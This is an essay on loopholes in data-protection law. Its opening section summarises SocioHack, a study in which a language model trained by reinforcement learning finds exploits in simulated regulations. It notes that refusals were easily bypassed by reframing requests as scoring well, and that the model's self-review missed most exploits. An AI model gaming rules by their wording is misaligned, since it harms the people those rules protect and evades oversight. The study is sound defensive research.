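Liu and colleagues asked whether the same kind of training would lead a model to exploit regulations. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations on subjects such as insider share dealing, airline tickets and generic drugs, and removed the amendments that had closed well-documented loopholes. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes. The last 20 move those institutions into fictional worlds, such as a magical academy, where what a model has read about real law helps it less.

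The model in training receives the rules, the scoring scheme and any patches so far. In a social media system, for example, it might earn one point for every 1,000 views and lose 100 points if the platform suspends its account. It does not receive the simulator's list of possible actions or their effects, and nobody tells it to look for loopholes. Training then repeats five steps.

1. The model writes six plans for scoring well under the rules.
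2. A second model translates each plan into actions, works out their effects and adds up the points.
3. A plan that violates a patch gets no reward. A valid plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more depending on its rank in the group.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write plans like those with above-average rewards.
5. The second model writes a patch against each successful exploit and adds it to the rules for the next round.

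A plan that beats the record and ranks first in its group therefore earns 2, while a safe plan that ranks last earns about 0.5. This scoring constantly rewards the model for finding something new that the latest patches still allow.

After ten rounds, or 60 plans, the researchers compared the results with the amendments they had removed. Recall is the share of those amendments whose loophole at least one plan exploited. Precision is the share of the model's exploits that matched an amendment. On the real regulations, recall was 61.25% and precision 90.85%. The researchers also tested three methods that did not train the model, each limited to 60 plans.

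| Recall (%) | Real regulations | Invented institutions | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| 60 independent attempts | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated attempts that take account of patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

Training gave the best result on real regulations, but only by 7.5 points, and in the fictional worlds asking the untrained model 60 times worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the small number of planted loopholes, which any method soon exhausts. The untrained model could already find about half of the loopholes. Training also seems to teach something general, because a model trained only on the real regulations scored over 15 points higher on the other two groups than models trained on those groups.

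In the airline system, the trained model had to reach its destination as cheaply as possible. Its plan included "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller who wants to get to a hub airport buys a cheaper ticket to somewhere beyond it and leaves at the hub. The judging model classified this single plan as exploiting nine of the ten loopholes that airlines later closed. However, the plan is a short list of money-saving tips, several only a few words long, and a lenient judge could match such a list to many amendments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may give broad plans too much credit, though it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs of plan and amendment.

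Memorisation may also explain some of the success. In the system based on American drug law, the earliest patches in training followed the order of real reforms. The first stopped drug companies from obtaining several 30-month delays against the same generic competitor, as Congress did in 2003. The next ones limited payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed. A model that has read about these reforms might reproduce them without working out anything about the rules. The fictional worlds partly control for this, and recall in them was still over 50%.

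### Why penalties and patches had little effect

Larger fines may do little to prevent the use of loopholes. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their scoring schemes by as much as 20, so that a 100-point loss became a 2,000-point loss. The model took longer to find its first loophole, but overall recall hardly changed. This makes sense if most of the penalties are for breaking the rules, because a plan that fits the rules' wording avoids those penalties whatever their size.

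Real companies might respond more strongly. If a company sees a 10% chance that a court will reject its reading of the law, a €1 million fine has an expected cost of €100,000, and a €20 million fine has an expected cost of €2 million. The second figure could easily exceed the value of the loophole. Fines probably deter evasion best where a company doubts that a court will accept its reading.

The researchers also extended training to 100 rounds in five of the real systems and found that loopholes kept accumulating. The totals ranged from 12 under the National Basketball Association's salary cap to 65 for airline tickets. Many patches addressed an exploit's wording but not its mechanism, so the model could rephrase the plan to comply with the patch.

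The same could happen to the invented location clause. Suppose the legislature adds that delivering a service does not include showing "relevant local offers". The provider then stops showing offers and charges shops for routing drivers past their doors. A patch aimed at the mechanism would instead forbid any payment that depends on where a customer goes.

Patches did limit exploits in the simulations. In most of the five systems, the best scores came early, in the first round for airline tickets and by round 12 for drug patents, and later exploits tended to score lower. By the final round, no new plans passed in four of the five systems. A legislature that kept patching might therefore reduce the harm from loopholes even as the number of known loopholes grew.

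Safeguards inside the models caught little. A model often refused when the researchers bluntly asked it to hack the system, but almost never when they asked for a high score under the same rules. The trained model, asked to review its own plans, flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It did better when a plan used openly legal or ethical language, and worse when the plan involved vague procedures or the interaction of several institutions.

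All of these outcomes come from a simulator, so they don't measure how much money or privacy anyone would lose in practice. Human annotators accepted 89.8% of the simulator's translations from plans into actions, so it is not wildly unreliable. A bigger limitation is that the benchmark covers very little data law. The only visible example is an amendment against pre-ticked consent boxes, which appears in the paper as an example of the judge's mistakes. The judge recorded a match for a plan that removed such boxes, even though the amendment required their removal.

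### Searching for loopholes in a draft

Researchers have also asked models for loopholes directly, mostly in tax law. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2026), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme had models check strategies for minimising American taxes, complete partial ones and devise others from scratch. They reported that one of the strategies was entirely new. Fratrič and colleagues (2025) built a prototype to help policymakers by exposing tax loopholes. These researchers designed their systems to find loopholes, whereas the SocioHack model found them because loopholes scored well.

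That difference matters for enforcement. If a company tells an AI agent to increase revenue from its location data and obey every applicable rule, the agent might find a loophole that nobody asked for. A court would then have trouble identifying any intention to evade the law.

AI also makes deliberate searches cheaper. Suppose a privacy clause costs a company €20,000 a year. If the company paid lawyers €50,000 to look for a way around it, recovering the fee would take two and a half years, even if they were certain to succeed. If a model can do the same search for €500, the company would recover the money in about nine days. Looking for loopholes has long been worthwhile in corporate tax, where the sums are large. It could now become worthwhile for obscure clauses in data law, and for companies too small to have a legal department.

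A legislature can run the same search before a law takes effect, as Liu and colleagues suggest, with experts checking the results. In the real American drug law, almost two decades passed between the original act of 1984 and the amendment that ended repeated delays to competition. Finding that loophole in the draft would have spared the public those delays.

A draft that passes such a test may still have serious loopholes, because the trained model missed nearly 39% of the amendments. The model's high precision on old regulations doesn't carry over to a new draft, which has no later amendments to check against, so lawyers would have to review each supposed loophole themselves. A statute may also remain in force for decades while the models that companies use improve every few months, so a draft that passed every test in 2026 could face much better searches for loopholes in 2030.

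Testing how people would respond to a law is harder than testing what its words allow. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, built a simulated society in which language models play citizens, judges and lawmakers. Their simulated employers and workers reproduced the familiar back-and-forth between labour law and attempts to evade it. But when they placed 10,000 simulated people in a bar-room quarrel, the results depended heavily on which language model played them. For one developing country, Qwen2.5 matched the official assault rate of 0.01%, while LLaMA 3.3 had 36% of people commit assault. The researchers suggest that poor countries under-report crime, but LLaMA also put the rate for a developed country at 12%, against an official 0.26%. A legislature could use a model to list possible loopholes, but shouldn't rely on one to predict how many companies will use them.

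Kolt expects AI agents to write and enforce law as well as use it, and warns that this could make legal doctrine more centralised and brittle. Stress-testing could contribute to this if every legislature relied on the same few models, because their statutes would all contain the loopholes those models miss. Using several models and some human lawyers would reduce the risk.

The defensive use looks promising for new laws but much less so for the many existing ones, which companies can search today and legislatures can amend only slowly. SocioHack's simulator needs a scoring scheme, and its judge needs a list of real amendments to identify a loophole. Similarly, anyone who tests a new location clause will have to spell out which uses would defeat its aim, something drafters often avoid. If the legislature left the word "secure" open on purpose, testers cannot classify scoring customers for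 fraud risk as a loophole or a permitted use until the legislature decides which it is.

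## Defining the purpose: open tests, closed lists and necessity

Once a legislature has decided which uses of data to prevent, it has to put that decision into words, and most data laws do this by limiting purposes. An open test allows a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one. A closed list allows only purposes named in advance, and a necessity test allows only what a requested service needs. Many laws combine these techniques, and companies have found ways around all of them.

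### Compatible purposes in European law

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to collect personal data "for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process it further in a way that is "incompatible with those purposes". Becker, Chokoshvili and colleagues (2024) break this principle into steps in *Purpose definition as a crucial step for determining the legal basis*. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, states its purposes. It then works out whether a planned use goes beyond them and, if so, whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

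Article 6(4) gives five factors for judging compatibility. Suppose the map provider in the invented location clause wants to reuse records of its customers' journeys, either to forecast traffic or to help a car insurer set those customers' premiums.

| Factor | Traffic forecasts | Insurance premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both help people reach a destination | Weak |
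| Context of collection, including the relationship with the customer | People expect a map to know about traffic | People asked for directions, not for a report on their driving |
| Nature of the data | Journeys can reveal visits to a clinic or a mosque | The same |
| Possible consequences | Slight for any one driver | A higher premium or a refusal |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes | The provider can pool the journeys and drop the names | Of little help, because the insurer has to know whose premium to change |

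Most lawyers would probably call the forecasts compatible and the premiums incompatible. But the article assigns no weights to the factors, lets the controller consider others and leaves the first assessment to the controller. A regulator may not review that assessment for years, if at all. The controller can also skip the factors if the customer consents to the new use or if certain laws authorise it. The GDPR also treats further use for scientific research or statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards, so the provider has a reason to call its forecasts statistics.

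Everything in the table depends on how the provider described its original purpose. If its terms had promised "safer and cheaper travel", the link to insurance would look closer. A working party of European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in a 2013 opinion, written under the law that preceded the GDPR. It concluded that phrases such as "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" would usually be too vague without more detail. By that standard, the invented clause's permission "to keep it secure" would probably be too vague as well.

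The GDPR never defines "purpose", and Becker and colleagues find it surprising that neither the regulation nor the official guidance prescribes how to specify one. They worry that universities may lack the money and legal expertise to work it out, and may therefore avoid sharing data for research. A large company can use the same uncertainty to argue for the interpretation it prefers.

In *On the Death of Purpose Limitation*, written while the GDPR was still a draft, Moerel and Prins argued more radically that the purpose test no longer limits data collection when a company defines its own service. When someone books a flight, the airline needs a name, a date of birth and a bank account number, so the purpose gives an objective test of which data it may collect. A company that sells smart home appliances, by contrast, has to collect data to provide its service at all. Because the company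 decides what that service is, it also decides which data the purpose justifies collecting.

They also complained that the tests overlap. Regulators asked whether a purpose was legitimate, whether the controller had a legal ground for the processing and whether any further use was compatible. Each question required a full review of the same facts, including the relationship between the controller and the individual and what the individual could reasonably expect. In their experience, most people who had to apply the tests missed the differences. They proposed a single test of whether the controller's legitimate interest outweighs the individual's interests. Their example was an app that predicts illness from people's health data. Most people would judge it differently depending on whether it served a company or the World Health Organisation, although the purpose would be the same.

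Their point about purposes that companies choose for themselves is strong, and it applies to the map provider that redefines its product as "maps and relevant local offers". Their proposed solution, a balancing test, is less convincing because it gives customers no fixed statement of purpose to check a later use against. Purpose limitation at least lets them compare that use with what the company told them at the start.

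Biega and Finck, in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, also reject the claim that the principle is obsolete. They cite studies of personalised search, recommendations and machine translation in which extra data brought diminishing returns, which means many systems could work with much less. This evidence is more direct support for collecting less data than for keeping data to one purpose, but it weakens the argument that modern services can't function without constant reuse. Biega and Finck also blame some of the practical difficulty on weak enforcement and a lack of concrete guidance.

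### Lists of permitted purposes in American law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows a credit bureau to supply a report on a consumer "under the following circumstances and no other". The list includes decisions on credit, insurance, employment and certain government benefits, as well as court orders and the consumer's own written instructions. It ends with a looser entry, a "legitimate business need" in a transaction that the consumer initiates. Someone who wants a report has to find an entry that fits, and nobody weighs the link between purposes or the likely consequences.

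A closed list can be effective. The credit bureau Trans Union used to sell marketers lists of people who had, for example, a car loan or two mortgages. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order to stop, because the lists counted as consumer reports and general marketing was not a permitted purpose.

Data brokers, which compile and sell profiles of people, usually avoid the list by arguing that they don't sell consumer reports. Under the Act's definition, information about a person becomes a consumer report only if someone uses it, expects to use it or collected it to help decide whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or something similar. A broker can therefore gather addresses, relatives and court records, and state in its terms that customers must not use them for such decisions. If the argument succeeds, the list does not apply, and the Act may leave uses that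 its drafters weren't worried about unregulated. For example, a curious neighbour could buy the profile without a permitted purpose, although an employer would still need one.

A disclaimer does not always protect a company from enforcement. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had marketed profiles to recruiters. Spokeo had added a notice that it was not a consumer reporting agency, but the Commission alleged that it did too little to stop customers from using the profiles for hiring. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule that would have brought many more brokers under the Act, including those that sell data about people's income or credit history. The Bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

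The privacy rule under HIPAA, the American health insurance law of 1996, has a much shorter core list. Hospitals, insurers and the other organisations it covers may use patients' information for "treatment, payment, or health care operations" without asking permission. Treatment and payment are fairly narrow, but the long definition of operations includes business planning and general administration as well as quality reviews and staff training. A hospital could fit many other uses under operations. Other provisions prevent this by generally requiring the patient's written authorisation for marketing and for selling the data. Outside treatment, the hospital must also try to use no more than the minimum necessary information.

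Congress came close to enacting a general list in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. It would have limited companies to what was reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product the person had requested, or for one of 17 other purposes. One entry covered people in danger of death or serious injury, so the map provider could have helped rescuers look for the missing hiker. Another allowed targeted advertising, subject to a right to opt out and limits on sensitive data. The length of the list shows the difficulty with this technique, since each entry prevents some harm from an overly strict rule but also gives companies another purpose they can claim for a doubtful use.

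### What the requested service needs

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, passed in 2024 and in effect since October 2025, sets a stricter necessity test. A company may collect only the personal data that is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer requested. It may collect, process or share sensitive data only when this is "strictly necessary" for that product or service, and it may not sell sensitive data. Precise location counts as sensitive, so most of what the map provider holds would fall under the "strictly necessary" standard.

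To apply the test, a regulator identifies the product the consumer asked for and checks whether the company could provide it with less data. A company would find it hard to justify collecting users' locations through a flashlight app. A taxi app needs the pickup point, but not the customer's movements for the rest of the day. Unlike the compatibility test, this one doesn't let a company justify a new use of data by showing that it is closely linked to an old one.

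The outcome then depends on what counts as the "specific product". If a provider bundles local offers with its map, a regulator can use the word "specific" to argue that a customer who asked for directions did not ask for the offers, but the statute does not specify how finely to divide a bundle. The ordinary standard also has a gap, because it restricts only collection. For later uses of data that is not sensitive, Maryland applies a test much like the European one, under which the new purpose must be reasonably necessary to or compatible with a disclosed purpose, unless the consumer consents.

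California's privacy law combines necessity and compatibility too. A business's use of personal information must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. The state's attorney general enforced this limit for the first time in a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a health information website, announced on 1 July 2025. Healthline had given advertising companies the titles of articles that people read, including one for readers newly diagnosed with HIV. Its privacy policy mentioned advertising in general terms, but the attorney general argued that readers would not expect the company to share a likely diagnosis.

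That is a useful answer to vague purposes, because a business cannot make a use acceptable just by mentioning it in a policy that few people read. The case also included more ordinary failures, such as failing to honour requests to opt out of targeted advertising, and because it settled, no contested trial tested the theory. Healthline agreed not to share titles that suggest a diagnosis, which turned an open standard into a narrow rule for one company. A record of ten visits to pages about HIV drugs might reveal as much as a title, and a court would probably have to apply the general standard to it.

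### Meta's changing grounds for the same adverts

Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a legal ground. These grounds include consent, a contract that the company cannot perform without the data, and a legitimate interest that the individual's interests do not override. Since May 2018, Meta has relied on each of these three at different times to justify choosing adverts based on people's behaviour.

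| Ground | Period | Length | Main rulings and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 25 May 2018 to 5 April 2023 | 58 months | Irish decisions of 31 December 2022, with fines of €390 million |
| Legitimate interest | 5 April to early November 2023 | 7 months | EU Court of Justice, 4 July 2023; ban across the European Economic Area, 27 October 2023 |
| Consent, with payment as an alternative | From November 2023 | 37 months by December 2026 | European Commission fine of €200 million, 23 April 2025 |

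Facebook's terms of service described personalised advertising as part of the service, so Meta argued that it needed people's data to perform its contract with them. The privacy group noyb filed complaints on the day the GDPR took effect. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the EU, initially accepted the contract argument. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities resolve their disagreements, overruled it in December 2022.

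The Irish fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram come to about €7 million a month over the 55 months before the decisions. Meta's European revenue in those years was well over $1 billion a month, according to its accounts. Not all of that revenue depended on personalised adverts, but the comparison suggests that a doubtful reading of the law was well worth defending.

Meta's next ground, legitimate interest, lasted only seven months because the Court of Justice considered both it and the contract argument in a case about a decision by Germany's competition authority. The court ruled that a contract justifies only processing that is "objectively indispensable" to what the customer is supposed to receive, and it doubted that personalised content met that test. It also found that users' interests outweighed Meta's, because they could not reasonably expect Meta to use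 their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even on a free service. Norway's regulator banned the practice in Norway and fined Meta a million kroner a day from August 2023, and the EDPB later extended the ban.

The same judgment helped Meta design its next arrangement, because the court observed that people who refuse consent must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In November 2023 Meta began asking Europeans to either consent or pay €9.99 a month on the web, or €12.99 on a phone. The following April the EDPB concluded that large platforms would rarely obtain valid consent from such a choice. In November 2024 Meta cut its prices and added a free option with less personalised adverts.

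The Commission's €200 million fine covered the months before that change and was imposed under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law with its own rule on consent. In December 2025 the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would offer a revised choice between fully personalised adverts and adverts based on less data.

Moerel and Prins had warned that companies misuse consent and contract for processing that would fail the legitimate interest test. Meta's contract argument fits that warning, since legitimate interest failed within months of Meta introducing it. But the sequence also supports necessity tests, because Meta could no longer succeed by describing advertising as part of the service once the court looked at the service itself to judge what was indispensable, though the judgment came more than five years after the complaints.

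### Attaching a purpose to a model

The adverts at least had an identifiable purpose, but a developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot say in advance whether people will use it to write poems, screen job applicants or discuss an illness. "To train an AI model" describes an activity and leaves the eventual purposes open, much like "future research", which the working party found too vague. Biega and Finck point out that removing one person's data from a finished model can be expensive, which makes it harder for a regulator to remedy training that is later found incompatible.

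Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe a further gap in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. In their example, a university hospital trains a model to recognise depression and anxiety disorders from patients' voice recordings. The patients volunteer the recordings for research that could improve psychiatric care, and the hospital anonymises both the data and the model. It then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on calls to its telephone hotline. Because the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict the sale. It does apply when the insurer assesses a particular applicant, but applicants may have to consent to get insurance. The insurer could also build the model into a larger scoring system that never displays or stores a diagnosis.

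Most of the people at risk here are not the patients who supplied the recordings, so a law that protects people through their own data is poorly suited to helping them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that developers should be allowed to train a model, use it and pass it on only for the purposes of its training data. A parallel rule would cover datasets. Anyone who trained a model on the hospital's recordings, even anonymous ones, would have to prove why the hospital collected them and keep to that purpose. Developers whose models could be reused in high-risk ways would also have to register with a supervisory authority.

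This would stop the insurer, provided that the authority could trace the model. The proposal is much harder to apply to a model trained on many sources, such as a recipe site, a car repair forum and a clinic. If the model could serve only the purposes that all three shared, it might have no permitted use at all. If it could serve any purpose that any one of them allowed, the clinic's records could help to sell car parts. Wording remains a problem even for a single source, because an insurer might present early detection of depression as part of "medical care". The proposal seems best suited to specialised models built from sensitive data, where the original purpose is narrow and reuse could do great harm.

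### The AI provisions of the Digital Omnibus

EU institutions are now considering a change in the opposite direction. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a proposal of 19 November to amend several digital laws, would add an Article 88c on AI to the GDPR. Under this article, a company that needs personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model could rely on legitimate interest, unless another law required consent or the individual's interests outweighed the company's. The Commission attached safeguards, including more transparency and an unconditional right to object.

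The proposal would also change purpose limitation directly. Further use for research would count as compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)", as quoted in *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the law firm William Fry. A new definition of scientific research would cover technological development and would not exclude commercial aims. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that companies could then develop commercial AI under exemptions meant for public-interest science. The data protection authorities were less concerned about this part. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, which summarises their joint opinion of February 2026, supports a common definition of research because it would make the law more certain.

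National governments changed their minds about the AI article. In April 2026 they explicitly opposed it in their draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Accounts of the next draft, dated 21 May, conflict. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) lists the legitimate-interest basis for AI among the deletions, while Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, report new wording with the same effect as the old article. On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, adopted a negotiating position that includes the article, renumbered 88bis.

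According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the text would let companies develop and operate AI with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. They would still have to weigh their interest against that of the people concerned, who would keep their existing right to object. Sensitive data, such as health records, could remain in training data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

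The Council's case is mainly economic. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne says the package will "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Supporters also want clearer law. Many AI developers already rely on legitimate interest, but others have disputed whether they may. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (CERRE, 2026) argues that writing it into the GDPR would remove uncertainty that has held back European AI. The EDPB considers a special provision unnecessary because it accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest can sometimes justify developing and deploying AI. That only partly reassures developers, because each company must still do its own balancing. Article 88bis would require the same balancing, so it would not reassure them further unless it also changed the likely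 result.

Critics fear that change. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful and that AI companies' profits would generally prevail over people's rights. It says the Council's safeguards add nothing because the duties they refer to already apply to all processing. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a response from teachers' unions to a leaked draft, objects more cautiously. It warns of a presumption that AI development is valuable to society, which would tilt the balance against students whose schools collected their data for teaching.

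"Automatically" seems too strong if the balancing test remains. Meta relied on legitimate interest for its adverts and lost, and an AI company could lose in the same way. noyb's criticism of the phrase "in the context of AI" is stronger. AI is a technique that can serve almost any purpose, so a permission defined by it does little to limit purposes. The map provider could use a machine-learning model to pick its local offers and argue that the adverts now counted as the operation of an AI system. Latvia warned in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in March that special rules for AI could undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

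The article also leaves open whether companies may train models on data they collected for another purpose. A legal ground for training does not by itself make training a compatible purpose. On the face of the GDPR, a company that collected messages so that people could talk to their friends would still have to show that training a model was compatible with that purpose or counted as research. EDRi wants the law to state that the balancing test still applies in full and that the new article creates no presumption in favour of AI. Without such a statement, companies could argue that a legislature that expressly allowed training on personal data must have meant to allow the reuse of old data as well.

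None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb names Germany among the supporters. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and in early October its political groups still disagreed widely, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The institutions would then negotiate, and any part of the text could still change.

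## Defining the data: personal, anonymous, sensitive and bulk

Limits on purpose apply only to data that the law covers. The GDPR restricts the use of personal data but not of anonymous data, and HIPAA's privacy rule stops applying once a hospital has removed enough detail from its patients' records. A company with a doubtful purpose can therefore avoid having to defend it by showing that the law doesn't cover its data. Legislators have drawn these boundaries with general standards, fixed lists and numerical thresholds, and two computer scientists have proposed a mathematical definition.

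### Who could identify the person

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to "an identified or identifiable natural person". Under recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the regulation's articles, whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them (reproduced in noyb's *GDPR Reform Draft Analysis v2*, 2025). The relevant factors include cost, time and available technology, so data can become personal as identification gets cheaper, even if neither the law nor the data changes.

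The standard leaves open whose means of identification count. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice considered whether the IP addresses that German government websites recorded for their visitors were personal data. The government could not match an address to a name, but the visitor's internet provider could, and German law seemed to provide a legal way to get the name after a cyberattack. The Court held that having such a way was enough to make the addresses personal data. It would not have been enough if identifying visitors had been illegal or had required disproportionate effort.

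Pseudonymised data raises the same question more often. A hospital that replaces its patients' names with codes and keeps the list that matches codes to names can still identify every patient, but a laboratory that receives only the codes may be unable to identify any of them.

### The comments on Banco Popular

The leading case on this concerns the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, which took over the rescue of Banco Popular Español in June 2017. The SRB later had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation, and invited them to comment on its preliminary decision. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the rescue. The SRB replaced the commenters' names with codes and kept the means of decoding them.

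Several commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed. The SRB went to the EU's General Court, which annulled the decision in 2023, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the Supervisor did not need to analyse each comment's content or effects. But the Court also held that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every ...". If the codes really prevent a recipient of the comments from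 identifying who wrote them, the comments may be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte.

This did not help the SRB, because its duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments. It knew who they were at that point, and only its own ability to identify them mattered. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify anyone. A sender cannot avoid this duty by coding the data later.

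The recipient gains much more from the judgment. If Deloitte held no personal data, data protection law did not require it to use the comments for only one purpose or to delete them. The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR uses the same definition, so a company could try to avoid the same duties by arranging to receive only coded records.

That would be difficult with location data. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. A company that received coded journeys from the map provider could look up the address where each journey began in the morning. If regulators apply the Court's test strictly, it should help a laboratory with coded blood samples far more than a broker with coded journeys.

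### The definition in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would have added three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June, reproduces them alongside the governments' changes. Under the first, information is not necessarily personal for everyone just because someone can identify the individual. Under the second, it is not personal for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the individual. Under the third, it does not become personal for that organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" has such means.

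The first two sentences stay fairly close to the SRB judgment, but the third departs from it. In that case and an earlier one about vehicle identification numbers, the Court reasoned that impersonal data can become personal, including for the sender, when the sender makes it available to someone who can identify people. An analysis of the proposal published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a Commission representative confirmed the aim of "overruling" this reasoning.

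Suppose a hospital sends coded records to a research firm, which then sells them to a data broker.

| Organisation | Can it identify patients? | Personal data under the Court's approach? | Personal data under the Commission's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes, it holds the list of names | Yes | Yes |
| Research firm that keeps the records to itself | No | No | No |
| Research firm that sells them to the broker | No | Yes | No |
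| Broker | Yes, by matching them with other files | Yes | Yes |

Under the proposal, the research firm could sell the records without needing a legal ground under the GDPR. Only the broker would have to comply, and regulators would have to find the broker before they could act.

Critics focused on this kind of chain. Berjon warns in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that large categories of advertising data would formally become non-personal, and that malicious buyers further along the chain could exploit them, for example to track soldiers and political leaders. White reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Stalla-Bourdillon argues in *Deja vu in data protection* that the wording largely disregards the state of the art in statistical disclosure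 control, and that it would make comparable tests in American privacy laws look stronger than Europe's. Several American states require a company that treats data as de-identified to promise publicly not to re-identify anyone and to bind recipients by contract, but the Commission's three sentences contained no such duties.

Truth on the Market defends the Commission's approach, arguing that otherwise an organisation might have to comply because someone could use a hypothetical tool to identify a person. This is a good argument for the second sentence, since a laboratory that can't find out whose blood it is testing can't easily answer a patient's request for a copy of the results. It is a much weaker argument for the third, because a seller can usually find out what kind of business its customer runs.

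The governments rejected all three sentences early on. A compromise text dated 20 February 2026 removed the new definition, according to the IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. It also removed a new Article 41a, which would have let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* calls these the Commission's two main amendments to the regulation.

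Some governments still wanted the law to address pseudonymisation, so in April the Council's presidency drafted an Article 29a. According to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the article would move the phrase about means reasonably likely to be used from the recitals into the binding text. It would also instruct the European Data Protection Board to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents a recipient from identifying people. The June draft added a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to a third party that can identify people. Under the accompanying recital, such data may become personal for both the sender and the third party, the opposite of the Commission's third sentence.

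The Council's negotiating position, adopted on 21 October, keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* observes that the definition stays the same only on the surface, because the new rules are meant to make AI training easier. How much easier will depend heavily on the Board's opinion.

Truth on the Market, writing about the May draft, objected that this lets a regulator define the limits of its own jurisdiction. The objection has some merit, although the Commission's version would also have left the detailed criteria to officials. Companies would also find it hard to challenge the regulator's definition. The General Court dismissed Meta's action against the Board's opinion on "consent or pay" because the opinion had no binding legal effects, and Meta's appeal was still pending in June. A company that disputes the Board's reading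 can still go to court over a decision against it, but it has to risk a fine first.

The European Parliament's first draft report would strengthen privacy protections and roll back some of the measures meant to ease compliance, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Tar (2026) covered the draft on 13 July in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*. Members then tabled many amendments. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) graded more than 1,000 of them and found that those from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, included limits on the scope of privacy protection. noyb campaigns against the package, but its findings suggest that Parliament could still revive a narrower definition. Until the institutions agree, the old definition and the SRB judgment apply.

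### Eighteen identifiers

American health law offers hospitals a list instead. Under HIPAA's "Safe Harbor", data stops being protected health information once the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone and fax numbers, email and internet addresses, account numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The hospital must cut dates to the year and group together everyone aged 90 or over. It may keep the first three digits of a postcode only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 residents.

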